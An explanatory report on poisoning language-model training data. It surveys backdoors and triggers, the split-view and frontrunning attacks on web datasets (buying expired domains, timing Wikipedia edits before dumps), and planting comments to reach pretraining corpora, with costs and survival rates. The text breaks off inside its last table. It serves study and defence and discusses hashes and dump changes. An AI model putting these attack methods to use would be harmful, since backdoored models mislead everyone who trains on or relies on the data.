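# Data Poisoning in Pretraining and in Fine-Tuning

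## Training stages and what poisoning means at each

In a data poisoning attack, the attacker adds or alters training examples so that the resulting machine-learning model behaves as the attacker wants. Developers train large language models first on trillions of words, mostly from web pages that strangers wrote and no employee will ever read, and then on much smaller datasets that they choose more carefully. An attacker reaches these two kinds of data by different routes, and a result about one may not hold for the other.

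### From web corpus to assistant

A language model uses a very large set of adjustable numbers, called parameters, to predict the next token in a text. Tokens are words or pieces of words. Most developers keep their training data private, including many who let anyone download the finished model. The Allen Institute for AI is an exception, having published both the data and the code for a family of models with 7 billion and 32 billion parameters. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) documents each step in building them.

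Pretraining is the first stage and by far the largest. At each position in a passage, the model assigns a probability to every token that might come next, and the training algorithm adjusts the parameters to make the actual next token slightly more probable. That token serves as the label, so nobody has to label the data by hand, but whoever writes the text also determines what the model is trained to predict.

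The Olmo 3 corpus contained 5.93 trillion tokens in 3.87 billion documents. Of those tokens, 76% came from Common Crawl (a public archive of the web), 14% from academic PDFs, 7% from code on GitHub, and 0.04% from Wikipedia and its sister site Wikibooks. The team filtered 252.6 billion crawled documents for spam, length, repetition and language, then removed duplicates, which left 9.7 billion. A classifier scored the remaining pages for quality, and the final mix favoured high-scoring pages, repeating some text up to seven times.

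Pretraining yields a base model, which continues text fluently but does not reliably answer questions or follow instructions. The Olmo team followed pretraining with two shorter rounds of similar training. The first, midtraining, used 100 billion tokens, many of them synthetic (written by other models). The second extended the model to long documents. Post-training, the steps that turn a base model into an assistant or agent, came next.

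In supervised fine-tuning, the model still learns by predicting text, but it now trains on prompts paired with example answers. "Fine-tuning" on its own usually means this step. For Olmo 3 Think, the version that writes out its reasoning before it answers, the team collected prompts from public datasets, including logs of real people talking to chatbots. Two models from other developers, QwQ-32B and DeepSeek R1, wrote most of the answers.

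Preference training gives the model two answers to the same prompt and makes the better one more probable relative to the worse. Ettinger and colleagues used direct preference optimization, which trains on the pairs without a separate scoring model. The better answers came from a 32-billion-parameter Qwen 3 model and the worse ones from a 0.6-billion-parameter version. Fine-tuning on the better answers alone made their model worse, and it improved only when it could learn from the contrast between the two. Much of what the model learns therefore depends on which answer is labeled "better".

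In reinforcement learning, the model writes a group of answers to each prompt instead of learning from example answers. A checker gives each answer a reward, and training favours an answer according to its reward minus the group's average. For mathematics, the checker is a program that compares the result with a reference answer. For code it is a set of tests, and for open-ended chat it is another language model. If every answer in a group earns the same reward, the model learns nothing from the prompt, and the Olmo training software discards the group.

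An attacker would have to produce something quite different to poison each of these stages. The amounts below are for the 7-billion-parameter Think model.

| Stage | Amount of data | Main origin | What a poisoned example would be |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | 5.93 trillion tokens, 3.87 billion documents | Public web pages | A document that shows or describes the planted behaviour |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 2,268,468 examples | Public prompts, answers from other models | A prompt with a bad answer presented as a good one |
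| Preference training | 200,000 pairs | Public prompts, answers from a strong and a weak model | A pair with the labels the wrong way round |
| Reinforcement learning | 104,869 prompts | Public sets of problems, with answers from the model in training | A prompt whose reference answer, test or judge rewards the planted behaviour |

The 32-billion-parameter model differs slightly in that its pretraining stopped at 5.5 trillion tokens and its fine-tuning set was about 15,000 examples smaller. There is also an Instruct version, which answers without a reasoning trace and had its own post-training sets (2,152,112 examples, 259,922 pairs and 171,950 prompts). Its fine-tuning began from the fine-tuned Think model, so anything hidden in the Think examples would have been part of the training of both models.

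The stages also differ in how much time and computing it takes to repeat them. Ettinger and colleagues report that training the 32-billion-parameter Think model took about 56 days on a cluster of up to 1,024 processors, roughly 47 for the base model and 9 for post-training. A developer who finds a problem in the preference data can plausibly rerun that step, but starting over from the web corpus would take far longer.

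### Backdoors, triggers and success rates

Some poisoning shifts a model's behaviour on all inputs. *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of attacks and defences, uses the term "safety alignment drift" for a general change in what a model refuses, whether it now refuses too little or too much. A backdoor is a narrower change, a planted behaviour that appears only when the input contains a particular trigger. The model otherwise behaves normally. Most poisoning experiments on language models plant backdoors, partly because they are harder to notice, since an ordinary evaluation does not contain the trigger and so does not produce the planted behaviour.

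The simplest trigger is a fixed word or string. Li and colleagues also count long text templates, topics and cues that carry over between languages, and recommend thinking of a trigger as a pattern of conditions. In practice, it matters who has to supply the trigger. *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (Hu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes rare strings, which the attacker must place where the model will read them, from ordinary strings, which turn up in the victim's own work without any action by the attacker after training.

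Researchers usually measure a backdoor by its attack success rate, the share of triggered tests in which the planted behaviour appears. That number means little until one knows how many tries each test allowed. Hu and colleagues, who built agents that issue commands to a computer, drew 32 responses per prompt and counted a success if any one of them showed the behaviour. Their reason is that a deployed agent meets the trigger many times and the attacker needs only one success. This is fair enough as a measure of danger, but it cannot stand beside a rate from single draws. Suppose a model misbehaves in 5% of single draws on every prompt. The chance of at least one misbehaviour in 32 draws is 1 − 0.95³², which is about 81%. By the same arithmetic, the 92.7% that Hu and colleagues report for their largest model would fit an average single-draw rate as low as 8% or as high as 92.7%. (They report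 the single-draw rates too, in an appendix.)

A high success rate alone also doesn't show that the behaviour depends on the trigger, since a model that always misbehaved would score 100%. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) therefore reports two more measures for a backdoor that makes a model switch from English to German. Clean accuracy is the share of responses that stay in English when the prompt has no trigger, and near-trigger accuracy is the same share when the prompt contains a string that resembles the trigger. For a different backdoor, which makes the model produce gibberish, the paper uses the increase in the output's perplexity (roughly, how improbable its tokens are) caused by the trigger instead of a success rate. It counts an increase of more than 50 as a successful attack.

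### What poisoning is not

Poisoning differs from prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in something the model reads during use, such as a web page or an email, though news reports often conflate the two. Prompt injection does not change the model's parameters and needs no access to training. Its effect ends once the text is no longer in the model's input, whereas a poisoned model keeps the planted behaviour wherever someone runs it. Li and colleagues make the same distinction, excluding attacks that work only through prompts, examples in the prompt or retrieved documents. An attacker can also combine the two methods by poisoning the training data to create a backdoor and later triggering it with an injected string.

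Tampering with a model's weights (another name for its parameters) is not data poisoning, because the attacker edits the model file directly and doesn't need the developer's training run. An adapter, a small add-on set of weights that users download and attach to a model they already have, is harder to classify. Its author may well have trained it on poisoned examples, but the person who downloads it never receives those examples and can't find them by inspecting their own data. For the victim, the problem is untrusted weights, so it makes sense to treat this case separately from data poisoning even though the resulting backdoor may be identical.

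Li and colleagues use "fine-tuning" for any later update of the parameters, including reinforcement learning from human feedback. Their "fine-tuning attacks" also include adapters and edited weights, so the term covers much more than poisoned example answers.

### Poison count and poison rate

The poison count is the number of poisoned examples in a dataset, and the poison rate is their share of the whole. The rate can be a share of examples or of tokens, which differ when poisoned documents are longer or shorter than average. The count can also be ambiguous for web data, because deduplication can reduce a hundred identical planted pages to one, while a training mix that repeats high-quality text can show the model one page several times.

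An experimenter's choice of which measure to hold fixed matters mostly because corpora differ in size. One of the main reasons they differ is a result about how to divide a fixed compute budget between model size and training text. *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022) examined this question using more than 400 trained models and found that the two should grow in proportion, so that doubling the parameters means doubling the tokens. To test this, the researchers trained Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter model, with the same compute budget as the 280-billion-parameter Gopher but four times the data. Chinchilla outperformed Gopher on a wide range of tasks.

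The rule comes from modelling the error as E + A/N^α + B/D^β, where N is the number of parameters, D is the number of training tokens, E is the error that no amount of training removes, and the other constants are fitted to real runs. Computation is roughly proportional to N × D. When that product is fixed, the ratio D/N that minimises the error generally depends on the compute budget. Because the fitted α and β are nearly equal, however, the best ratio stays close to (B/A)^(1/α) as the budget grows. *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) gives the derivation and notes that with α near 0.35, a B about 2.85 times A gives the familiar figure of 20 tokens per parameter. Researchers call a model with that ratio Chinchilla-optimal.

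Suppose an attacker writes documents of 1,000 tokens each and wants them to make up 0.01% of a corpus's tokens. A Chinchilla-optimal model with 1 billion parameters trains on 20 billion tokens, so the attacker needs 2 million poisoned tokens, or 2,000 documents. The same rate requires 20,000 documents for a model with 10 billion parameters and 200,000 for one with 100 billion. If the attacker writes only 2,000 documents, the rate falls to 0.001% for the 10-billion-parameter model and 0.0001% for the 100-billion-parameter model.

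Souly and colleagues find that poisoning in pretraining depends more on the number of poisoned documents than on their share of the training data. Earlier work on pretraining assumed an attacker who controls a fixed percentage of the data. If the percentage were what mattered, large models would be harder to poison because they train on more clean text. The study's standard set of 250 poisoned documents, about 420,000 tokens, was 0.0035% of the training tokens for a model with 600 million parameters and 0.00016% for one with 13 billion.

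In the Olmo 3 pipeline, the same 250 examples would make up about 0.0000065% of the pretraining documents, 0.011% of the fine-tuning examples for the 7-billion-parameter Think model and 0.125% of its preference pairs. Rates that seem equally negligible can differ by a factor of thousands between stages, so comparing stages by percentage alone is nearly useless.

Experimenters favor the Chinchilla-optimal ratio, about 20 training tokens per parameter, because it gives them a principled size for each corpus. Developers often go far beyond it because, as *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) explains, a small model with extra training is cheap to run. The 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 was pretrained on nearly 850 tokens per parameter, over forty times the Chinchilla-optimal ratio. A finding at 20 tokens per parameter is still evidence about such a model, but applying it requires a good deal of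 extrapolation.

### Five points of comparison

Li and colleagues leave pretraining poisoning almost entirely out of their survey, arguing that it differs too much from attacks on fine-tuning in the resources it takes, what the attacker can do and what defenders can assume. That seems right, and it is a reason to compare the stages on five separate points instead of asking which is more dangerous. Access is who can get an example into the data. Resources are the money, time and effort the attacker spends to do so. Quantity is how many poisoned examples the attack needs, with the count and the rate reported separately. Persistence is how much of the planted behaviour remains after further training on clean data, which matters most for pretraining because so much training follows it. Detection is how likely the developer is to find the poison, in the data or in the finished model, and remove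 it.

The answers depend on one another. For instance, an attack that needs few examples is usually cheaper, but a cheap attack on the web corpus gains the attacker nothing if ordinary post-training removes its effect.

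## Split-view and frontrunning attacks on web datasets

In most research on data poisoning, the researchers alter part of a dataset themselves, train a model on it and measure the damage. Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues (2023), in *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical*, asked how an outsider could be sure of getting altered content into a dataset collected from the web, since a developer collects only part of the web and the outsider doesn't know in advance which part. At the time they knew of no real poisoning attack on such a dataset, and they suggested that one explanation was that earlier research had ignored how an attacker would do this.

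"Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets Is Practical" introduced two attacks, split-view and frontrunning poisoning. Both assume an attacker with little money, no special skill and no inside knowledge beyond the list of web addresses that the dataset draws on. The attacker can change the content at a few of those addresses, but can't add addresses to the list or rewrite their captions. Both attacks also assume that everyone who builds, publishes or downloads the dataset behaves honestly.

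### Lists of addresses and stored copies

Some image datasets are published as a list of web addresses, each with a caption or label, and each user downloads the images separately. Carlini and colleagues call these distributed datasets. LAION-5B, for instance, lists five billion image addresses with captions, and the images would fill several hundred terabytes. Maintainers may publish only the list for reasons that include storage, privacy and copyright.

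Other datasets are snapshots. A curator copies the content at a particular time, publishes the copy, and usually makes a new one every month or so. Wikipedia and Common Crawl both work this way.

Anyone who downloads a dataset from a list of web addresses assumes that each address still serves what it did when the maintainers indexed it. In split-view poisoning, an attacker takes over an address after that point and changes what it serves, so later users receive different content from what the maintainers saw. The attacker doesn't need to know when anyone will download the data, because every download gets the altered content for as long as the attacker controls the address.

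All users of a snapshot get the same copy, and they assume that moderators removed any bad edits before the curator took the snapshot. Frontrunning poisoning breaks this assumption by making a bad edit just before the page is copied. Suppose the curator copies a page at time t and moderators need time Δ to notice and undo a bad edit. An edit made between t − Δ and t will be in the copy. Moderators will later undo it on the live page, but it stays in the snapshot permanently.

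### Buying expired domains

Domain holders lease their names, and if a holder stops renewing, anyone can register the name. Criminals already buy lapsed domains that people or other websites still trust, including those of defunct banks and of sites that once hosted code for other websites. The addresses in a dataset index create a similar risk, because they keep pointing to a domain after it changes hands.

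To find out how much data an attacker could buy, Carlini and colleagues looked up every domain in ten datasets. They ran the lookups from two data centres in May 2022 and again in August. They counted a domain as expired if all four lookups found no record of it, and as buyable if a registrar also offered it for sale. They excluded domains held by squatters, who buy names to resell and are slow and expensive to deal with. They later added three datasets released after the first version of the paper. The download figure for Conceptual 12M comes from Carlini's talk slides, *Poisoning web-scale training datasets is practical*.

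| Dataset | Released | Entries (millions) | Share on expired domains | Share buyable for $1,000 (at least) | Downloads per month (at least) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMC4-FF | 2023 | 375 | 0.14% | 0.01% | no figure |
| Falcon RefinedWeb | 2023 | 276 | 0.24% | 0.02% | no figure |
| OBELISC | 2023 | 353 | 0.09% | 0.01% | no figure |
| LAION-2B-en | 2022 | 2,323 | 0.29% | 0.01% | 7 |
| LAION-2B-multi | 2022 | 2,266 | 0.55% | 0.02% | 4 |
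| LAION-1B-nolang | 2022 | 1,272 | 0.37% | 0.02% | 2 |
| COYO-700M | 2022 | 747 | 1.51% | 0.10% | 5 |
| LAION-400M | 2021 | 408 | 0.71% | 0.05% | 10 |
| Conceptual 12M | 2021 | 12 | 1.19% | 0.12% | 33 |
| CC-3M | 2018 | 3.3 | 1.04% | 0.08% | 29 |
| VGG Face | 2015 | 2.6 | 3.70% | 0.17% | 3 |
| FaceScrub | 2014 | 0.10 | 4.51% | 0.61% | 7 |
| PubFig | 2010 | 0.06 | 6.48% | 0.32% | 15 |

Older datasets tend to be more exposed because more of their domains have had time to lapse, but new ones are vulnerable too. On the day COYO-700M was released, an attacker could have bought expired domains hosting 0.1% of its images for under $1,000. Collecting the dataset had taken nearly a year, and some of the domains collected first had expired by the end.

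The team write that, at July 2023 prices, less than $60 a year would buy control of at least 0.01% of each dataset. This claim is safest for LAION-400M and COYO-700M, because the abstract makes it only for those two and the caption of the cost graph has "often" instead of "each". For LAION-400M, 0.01% is about 41,000 images. Earlier poisoning experiments on uncurated data often needed no more than that percentage.

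Buying a domain affects only people who download the dataset afterward, so the threat also depends on how many people still download these datasets. The team bought six domains from each of the original ten datasets, three that hosted the most images and three chosen at random, and logged about 15 million requests a month. To exclude web crawlers and other visitors, they counted an internet address as a downloader only if it requested at least 90% of the dataset's images on the team's domains, contacted all six domains, and made at least half of its requests there for that dataset. They counted over 800 downloads in six months. The true number is probably higher, since people often download only part of the billion-image datasets and the rules exclude them. The team could have sent all of these users poisoned images, but returned error messages instead.

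To check whether anyone had already carried out this attack, the team looked for domains that had changed hands since a dataset's release and now served different images. They had the original images for CC-3M, and among its domains that hosted more than ten images, they found one match, owned by a squatter who was serving advertisements. A stricter comparison found two more, but both had the same owners before and after their registrations lapsed.

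LAION-400M was harder to check because nobody had saved the original images, only numerical summaries of them. By August 2022, 4.2 million of its 5.6 million domains hosted at least one changed image. The team sampled a few thousand domains, including the 700 with the most changes, and found nothing malicious. This is decent evidence that nobody had mounted a large, clumsy attack on either dataset by 2022. The search could easily have missed a small attack, particularly on LAION-400M, where a few thousand altered images would hardly stand out among the many innocent changes.

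### The test on LAION-400M

An attacker who buys 0.01% of an image dataset controls the images but not their captions. To test whether such an attacker can still do damage, Carlini and colleagues trained a CLIP-type model, which learns to represent pictures and text as points in the same space, with each picture close to its own caption. The model classifies a picture by finding the label whose text lies nearest, so the captions are in effect the training labels.

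Because the captions were fixed, the team chose images whose existing captions suited the attack. For example, many images on domains that are for sale have captions that mention apples. If a buyer of those domains replaces a thousand such images with one unrelated picture, a model trained on the dataset learns to associate that picture with the word "apple". The team replaced images only in their own copy of the dataset, and for each of two goals they used domains that would have cost no more than $1,000 in total.

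The attacks aimed either to make the model classify a chosen picture as an unrelated object or to make the safety filter of the image generator Stable Diffusion flag a harmless picture as not safe for work. They targeted ten pictures for each goal, with 1,000 poisoned images per picture, or 0.00025% of the dataset. The misclassification attack worked for 60% of the pictures. The attack on the filter had a success rate above 90% according to the paper's main text and of 90% according to an appendix.

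These percentages are shares of ten pictures in a single trained model, so 60% means six pictures, and another run could well give five or eight. Because training is expensive, the team ran all twenty attacks at once. The training data included about 20,000 poisoned images, around 0.005% of the total. Each attack targeted a particular picture, so none used a trigger. The test is good evidence that attackers don't need to control the captions, but weak evidence about exact success rates.

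### Why Wikipedia snapshots were predictable

Vandals constantly edit Wikipedia, and volunteers often undo the damage within minutes. But Wikipedia forbids crawling the live site, so people who train models use the complete copies it publishes, called dumps. Wikipedia supplied over 75% of the words in the training data of BERT, an early language model, and all of the text in the WikiText dataset. It makes up a much smaller share of some recent corpora, such as Olmo 3's.

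When Carlini and colleagues studied the process, a dump of English Wikipedia began on the 1st and the 20th of each month and took nearly a day. Several programs ran in parallel. Each had a block of articles and copied them in order of their identification numbers, at a pace that hardly changed from one dump to the next. Any given article's turn therefore came about as long after the start as it had the time before:

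tᵢ ≈ t₀ + (tᵢ,prev − t₀,prev)

Here tᵢ is the time at which the dump copies article i, t₀ is the start of the dump, and "prev" marks the same quantities for the previous dump. Wikimedia, the foundation that runs Wikipedia, published the start times live but not the time for each article, which can be estimated from the public edit history. Each article must have been copied after its last edit that appears in the previous dump and before its first edit that does not. Edits to neighbouring articles in the queue narrow the range further.

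The team reconstructed the past copying times with an average error of at most 27 minutes, and most of their predictions for the next dump were off by no more than roughly 30 minutes. Adding the two errors, they conclude that an attacker could time an edit to within about an hour of the copying.

A malicious edit made shortly before Wikipedia is copied works only if it is still there when the copy is made. To measure how long reverts took, the team searched all edits to English Wikipedia between January 2021 and June 2022 for comments containing words like "revert". They assumed that each revert undid the edit immediately before it. About half of the reverts came within five minutes, but 32% took more than an hour, and the team put the average at 2.5 hours. If an attacker can time edits to within an hour of the copying, each edit therefore has a reasonable chance of being included.

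### The 6.5% estimate

An edit can fail to reach the dump because it comes too late, after the copying, or because it comes so early that someone reverts it first. Carlini and colleagues combine the two risks in one formula. For each article they know only that the copying happened somewhere between an earliest time tᵢ(low) and a latest time tᵢ(high). The attacker edits at the predicted time plus a shift, which is the same for all articles. Each article then contributes

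(1 − p_rev) × 1[edit time ≤ tᵢ(low)]

where p_rev is the probability that someone reverts the edit before tᵢ(high), and the second factor is 1 if the edit comes no later than tᵢ(low) and 0 otherwise. The average over all articles is the estimated share of edits that get into the dump.

Suppose the program copied an article sometime between 10:00 and 10:54. An edit made at 9:50 is early enough, but it must then survive 64 minutes, and the chance of that is a little under 32%. An edit made at 10:10 contributes nothing, even though the program may not have reached the article until 10:40. The formula gives a lower bound because it assumes the earliest possible copying time when judging whether an edit is too late, and the latest when judging how long it must survive. The team tried a range of shifts, and the best one gave an average of 0.065.

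"Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical" describes its estimate as the ability to poison 6.5% of Wikipedia's documents. The figure is better understood as the chance that any one attempt succeeds, since nobody could edit every article in a day. The paper acknowledges that edit rate limits and bans for abuse would get in the way. At 6.5% per attempt, an attacker who wanted 250 altered pages in the dump (the standard number of poisoned documents in the pretraining experiments of Souly and colleagues) would need about 3,850 edits. That much vandalism at once would probably attract attention. An attacker targeting a dozen particular articles would have an easier time and could also try again after a revert, which the estimate leaves out.

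Several of the assumptions are rough. The team chose the best shift with hindsight, though they argue that an attacker could find a good one from past dumps. The reverts they studied probably include ordinary disagreements between editors, which may take longer to settle than obvious vandalism. The team also left out bad edits that nobody reverted, which would stay in place until the dump. Test edits would have resolved some of these uncertainties, but the team thought making them would be unethical.

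The 6.5% estimate also seems inconsistent with the paper's report that volunteers revert about 90% of bad edits within a day. If so, an attacker could ignore the predictions, make every edit a day early, and still get about 10% of the edits into the dump, which is better than the supposed optimum. Perhaps the 90% is a rounded figure, or perhaps the team only tried shifts of a few hours. The estimate is reliable only to about an order of magnitude.

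The attack often works better on non-English Wikipedias. The team repeated the analysis for 35 of the 39 in Wiki-40B, a dataset for training multilingual models, and found 22 easier to poison than the English one. The estimates ranged from 0.95% to 25.3%, with a median of 8.2%. A small Wikipedia takes less time to copy and changes less between dumps, which makes the timing easier to predict. Multilingual datasets also tend to rely more on Wikipedia than English ones do.

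### Content hashes against split-view poisoning

A cryptographic hash is a short fingerprint that a program computes from a file. Any change to the file changes the hash, and nobody knows a practical way to make a different file with the same hash. If the maintainers of a dataset publish a hash next to each address, the user's download program can compute the hash of each file it receives and discard any that don't match. This stops split-view poisoning completely if the maintainers computed the hash before the attacker took over the address and the user's program does the comparison.

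Hashes can show that an image has changed since it was indexed only if download programs check them and they were computed from the original image. PubFig and FaceScrub already came with hashes, but when Carlini and colleagues examined the six most popular download programs for each dataset, they found only one per dataset that could check them. Nobody kept the original images of LAION-400M, so hashes for that dataset are presumably computed from a later download.

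Checking hashes also discards a lot of good data. Websites resize, crop and re-encode their images for ordinary reasons, and each change breaks the match. Of the 3.3 million images in CC-3M, 2.9 million were still online in 2023, but only 1.1 million still had their original hash. Requiring a match would therefore lose two thirds of the dataset. Perceptual hashes, which tolerate small changes to an image, would save more of it, but an attacker can design a poisoned image that still matches.

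Six of the datasets adopted the recommendation: CC-3M, Conceptual 12M, LAION-400M and the three parts of LAION-5B. The team also added an optional hash check to img2dataset, the program that made about three quarters of the requests to the team's domains. The LAION-400M maintainers made their hashes optional too because, according to the team, many people would rather have an accurate model than a secure one. The three datasets from 2023 in the table came out without hashes, after the first version of the paper had described the attack.

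The reviewers for the 2024 IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy accepted the paper but complained that the attack works only where standard integrity checks are missing, and so exposes no fundamental flaw. The team replied that every large dataset of the past decade lacked such checks. That is an exaggeration, since they mention one themselves, YFCC100M, that users can get as a single central copy. But their comparison with SQL injection, an old attack that slips commands into a website's database queries, is fair. SQL injection also has a well-known and complete defence, and it still causes harm wherever programmers don't use it.

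### Changing how snapshots happen

Hashes don't help against frontrunning, because the snapshot itself contains the altered page. The remedy is to give moderators more time, and Carlini and colleagues proposed two ways for Wikipedia to do this.

Wikipedia could copy its articles in random order over a full day. An attacker who didn't know when an article would be copied would have to keep a bad edit in place all day to be sure of success. Because reverts take 2.5 hours on average, the team estimate that this would protect 1 − 2.5/24, or about 89.5%, of articles. This assumes the attacker doesn't use new accounts to restore the edit after each revert.

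Alternatively, Wikipedia could copy each article, hold the copy for a while, and apply any corrections trusted moderators made in the meantime before releasing it. If it applied corrections from anyone, an attacker could use the waiting period to delete good text. Extending the window from five minutes to a day would raise the share of bad edits that moderators catch from 50% to 90%, though an attacker could make detection less likely by choosing articles that get little attention or a language with few moderators. Neither proposal would stop an edit that looks correct to a human reader.

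Wikimedia's researchers acknowledged the problem before the paper came out. The foundation has since rebuilt its dump process, but apparently for other reasons. *Production-level file export (aka dump) of MW Content in XML* (2025), an entry in Wikimedia Phabricator, the foundation's public task tracker, lists the aims as guaranteeing a level of service and retiring the old process. The new system writes its files from a central table of page content.

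In January 2026, Wikimedia staff decided to publish these new files and make all dumps monthly, ending the mid-month run (Wikimedia Phabricator, *Publish Dumps 2 to dumps.wikimedia.org and provide only monthly dumps*, 2026). The Wikimedia Foundation's download page, *Wikimedia Downloads*, now directs users to the new files and marks the old XML dumps as deprecated. Monthly dumps give an attacker half as many opportunities, but their schedule is just as predictable, and the January decision includes neither a random order nor a waiting period.

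The 6.5% estimate doesn't apply to the new files, because it depends on the old programs processing the articles in order. It may still be relevant to one old file, which combines articles and templates. When a user asked about that file, a developer replied on Wikimedia Phabricator that there was no plan to remove it from the old system.

Staff also added SHA-256 hashes to the new files (Wikimedia Phabricator, *Implement the data layout, UI, and documentation for the XML file export*, 2025). An October 2024 status note on Wikimedia Phabricator describes periodic checks for page versions that are missing from the central table or don't match the original. Both measures guard against errors in copying and downloading, but neither detects a malicious edit that the system copies accurately.

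People who build datasets could add the waiting period themselves. Wikimedia also publishes the full history of each page, so they could take the latest version that had stood unchallenged for, say, a week. The text collection in Hugging Face's *wikimedia_filtered* instead uses only the most recent version of each page in the March 2025 dumps of the English-language wikis. Wikimedia Enterprise, the foundation's commercial service, offers a ready-made dataset from a snapshot taken in May 2026 and mentions pretraining as a use for it. If a fixed copy like that contains a bad edit, everyone who trains on it gets the edit, even if volunteers quickly removed it from the site.

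### Which text corpora the attacks reach

Carlini and colleagues tested split-view poisoning on captioned images and did not train a language model on text poisoned by either attack. Whoever controls a web page can change its text as easily as its images, so a text corpus distributed as a list of URLs would be open to the same attack. But text takes up far less space than images, and the makers of large text corpora, such as the Olmo 3 corpus, usually distribute the text itself. Buying a domain after such a corpus is released does not change what people download.

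The three datasets from 2023 in the table are borderline cases. MMC4-FF and OBELISC consist of web documents with images between passages of text, and Falcon RefinedWeb is mainly known as a text corpus for language models. The exposed entries are presumably the links to images, so they would concern someone training a model on both images and text much more than someone using only the text.

Frontrunning affects text datasets directly. Any corpus that includes a Wikipedia dump also includes the bad edits in that dump, as does any dataset later derived from the corpus.

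Common Crawl, the largest source of text for Olmo 3, takes snapshots of the web but, unlike Wikipedia, has no moderators to revert malicious changes. Split-view poisoning in the strict sense doesn't apply to a crawl that has already been published, because everyone receives the same stored pages. But an attacker can still buy an expired domain, put new pages on it and wait for a later crawl to collect them. A hash would only confirm that the poisoned page is the one the crawler saw. Carlini and colleagues concede that they have no general defence against this. They suggest trusting content only if it appears on many different websites, which would make the attack harder but not impossible. The attack is also less certain to work than split-view poisoning, because the crawler has to visit the page and the developer's filters have to keep it.

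## Whether planted text survives crawling and filtering

A page on the public web becomes training data only if a crawler fetches it, an extraction program keeps its text, and the developer's filters accept the result. Most pages fail one of these steps. The Olmo 3 team, for example, kept about 4% of the crawled documents they started with. An attacker therefore doesn't know how many of their planted pages a model will train on.

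In *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026) used a method they call HALFLIFE to estimate the inclusion probability, the chance that text planted on a web page ends up in the final training corpus. They considered an attacker who owns no websites and posts comments on other people's. This attacker doesn't know which pages a crawler will visit and has no access to the developer's data, but can run the filtering programs that open projects publish.

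### Three probabilities

The estimate is a product of three terms:

P(included) = P(injectable) × P(captured | injectable) × P(not filtered | captured, injectable)

The vertical bar means "given that". A page is injectable if an outsider can put text on it. The text is captured if it remains after a program converts the saved page to plain text.

Graf and colleagues scanned 181,857 pages from a Common Crawl collection made at the end of 2025 and detected comments on 3.4% of them. They then took saved copies of pages with comments, replaced the real comments with planted questions and answers averaging 37.5 words, and ran the extraction program that the Olmo team had used. The program is meant to remove menus and other clutter, but it sometimes removes comments too. The planted text survived extraction 71.9% of the time.

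The third term comes from the filters for Dolma 3, the Olmo team's pretraining corpus. Simple rules about length, repetition and blocked addresses removed most of the pages, and a language filter and a quality classifier then removed more than half of the remaining pages. The table shows what happens to a million crawled pages during this process, assuming the attacker comments wherever possible.

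| Step | Share that passes | Pages left out of 1,000,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Page has comments | 3.4% | 34,000 |
| Planted comment survives text extraction | 71.9% | 24,400 |
| Page passes the simple rules | 28.8% | 7,040 |
| Page passes the English filter | 40.4% | 2,840 |
| Page passes the quality classifier | 47.1% | 1,340 |

The last three steps together let through about 5.5%, and 0.034 × 0.719 × 0.055 is about 0.13%, though the paper's introduction gives 0.15%. Deduplication made no difference, presumably because each comment was on a different page.

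These filters accept or reject whole pages, so a comment's survival depends largely on the article above it. Pages with their original comments passed 7.2% of the time, which the team did not consider significantly different from the 5.5% for pages with planted comments. The team also had GPT-4.1 revise planted comments over several rounds, telling it which ones had survived, but the survival rate hardly changed. An attacker would probably gain more by choosing pages well. Posting only on English pages, for example, would avoid most of the losses at the language filter and could raise the survival rate from 5.5% to nearly 14%.

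### What 250 poisoned pages would take

If each planted page has probability p of ending up in the corpus, an attacker who wants n poisoned pages there has to plant about n/p. For the 250 documents in Souly and colleagues' study, with p = 0.0013, that is roughly 190,000 pages. Graf and colleagues give a range of 100,000 to a million pages and think an attacker could plant that many through automated commenting.

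The figure of 190,000 pages overstates the attacker's work, because a program can skip the pages with nowhere to comment. Only about 6,300 of the pages have comments, so the attacker would need to post about 6,300 comments. About 4% of those would reach the corpus, which gives the 250.

Some sites require an account to comment. In a separate count of 372,883 pages with comment systems, Graf and colleagues found that about 23% accepted comments from visitors without one. If the same share applies to the 3.4%, an attacker who refuses to create accounts would have to search about 820,000 pages to post the same 6,300 comments. The team don't estimate the cost, but spammers have long used programs to search pages and post short messages at scale.

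The comments would also be harder to notice than the roughly 3,850 Wikipedia edits that the same target would require. Those edits would all appear on one site that many volunteers watch, while the comments would be scattered across thousands of unrelated sites, and most moderators would see one or two. But WordPress runs on 85% of the pages with comment systems, so stricter default settings in WordPress could block many of these comments.

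The 250 is the weakest number in the calculation. The documents that Souly and colleagues planted averaged about 1,700 tokens, while a comment of 37.5 words is about 50. At that length, 250 comments would supply about 12,500 poisoned tokens instead of 420,000, and each comment would be surrounded by an ordinary article. The earlier result doesn't show that this would be enough. When Graf and colleagues trained their own models on planted text, the lowest dose they tried was 0.001% of tokens, though a smaller one might work. For their largest model, with 1.3 billion parameters, 0.001% is about 10,000 comments in the corpus, and an attacker would have to post around 260,000 to get that many included.

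Graf and colleagues also point out that 0.13% of Common Crawl is more than Wikipedia's 0.067% share of the documents in Dolma 3. The 0.13% figure is for an attacker who has commented on every page that allows it, so the comparison is a poor guide to a realistic attack.

### Advertisements and rewriting

Buying advertisements does not get text into Common Crawl, although automated exchanges will distribute an advertisement to thousands of sites without asking their owners. Graf and colleagues examined more than a million advertising slots in Common Crawl and found no text advertisements. Nearly 93% of the slots were empty placeholders, because advertisements load only when a browser runs the page's JavaScript, and Common Crawl saves pages without running it.

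Some crawlers run the code, so the team revisited 10,000 pages with one. Most of the slots now filled, but usually with a separate document from the advertising company that isn't part of the page's own text. About 5.6% contained text in the page itself, but on inspection this was all either Google's suggested topics or stray code, and none of it came from an advertiser.

Comments that pass the filters may still be altered before training, because some developers have a language model rewrite web pages in cleaner prose. Graf and colleagues tried this on pages that had passed every filter, having GPT-4o-mini rephrase each paragraph in the style of Wikipedia.

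| What the attacker planted | Share of pages where it survived rewriting |
|---|---|
| Random characters after a trigger, to make the model answer with gibberish | 1.2% |
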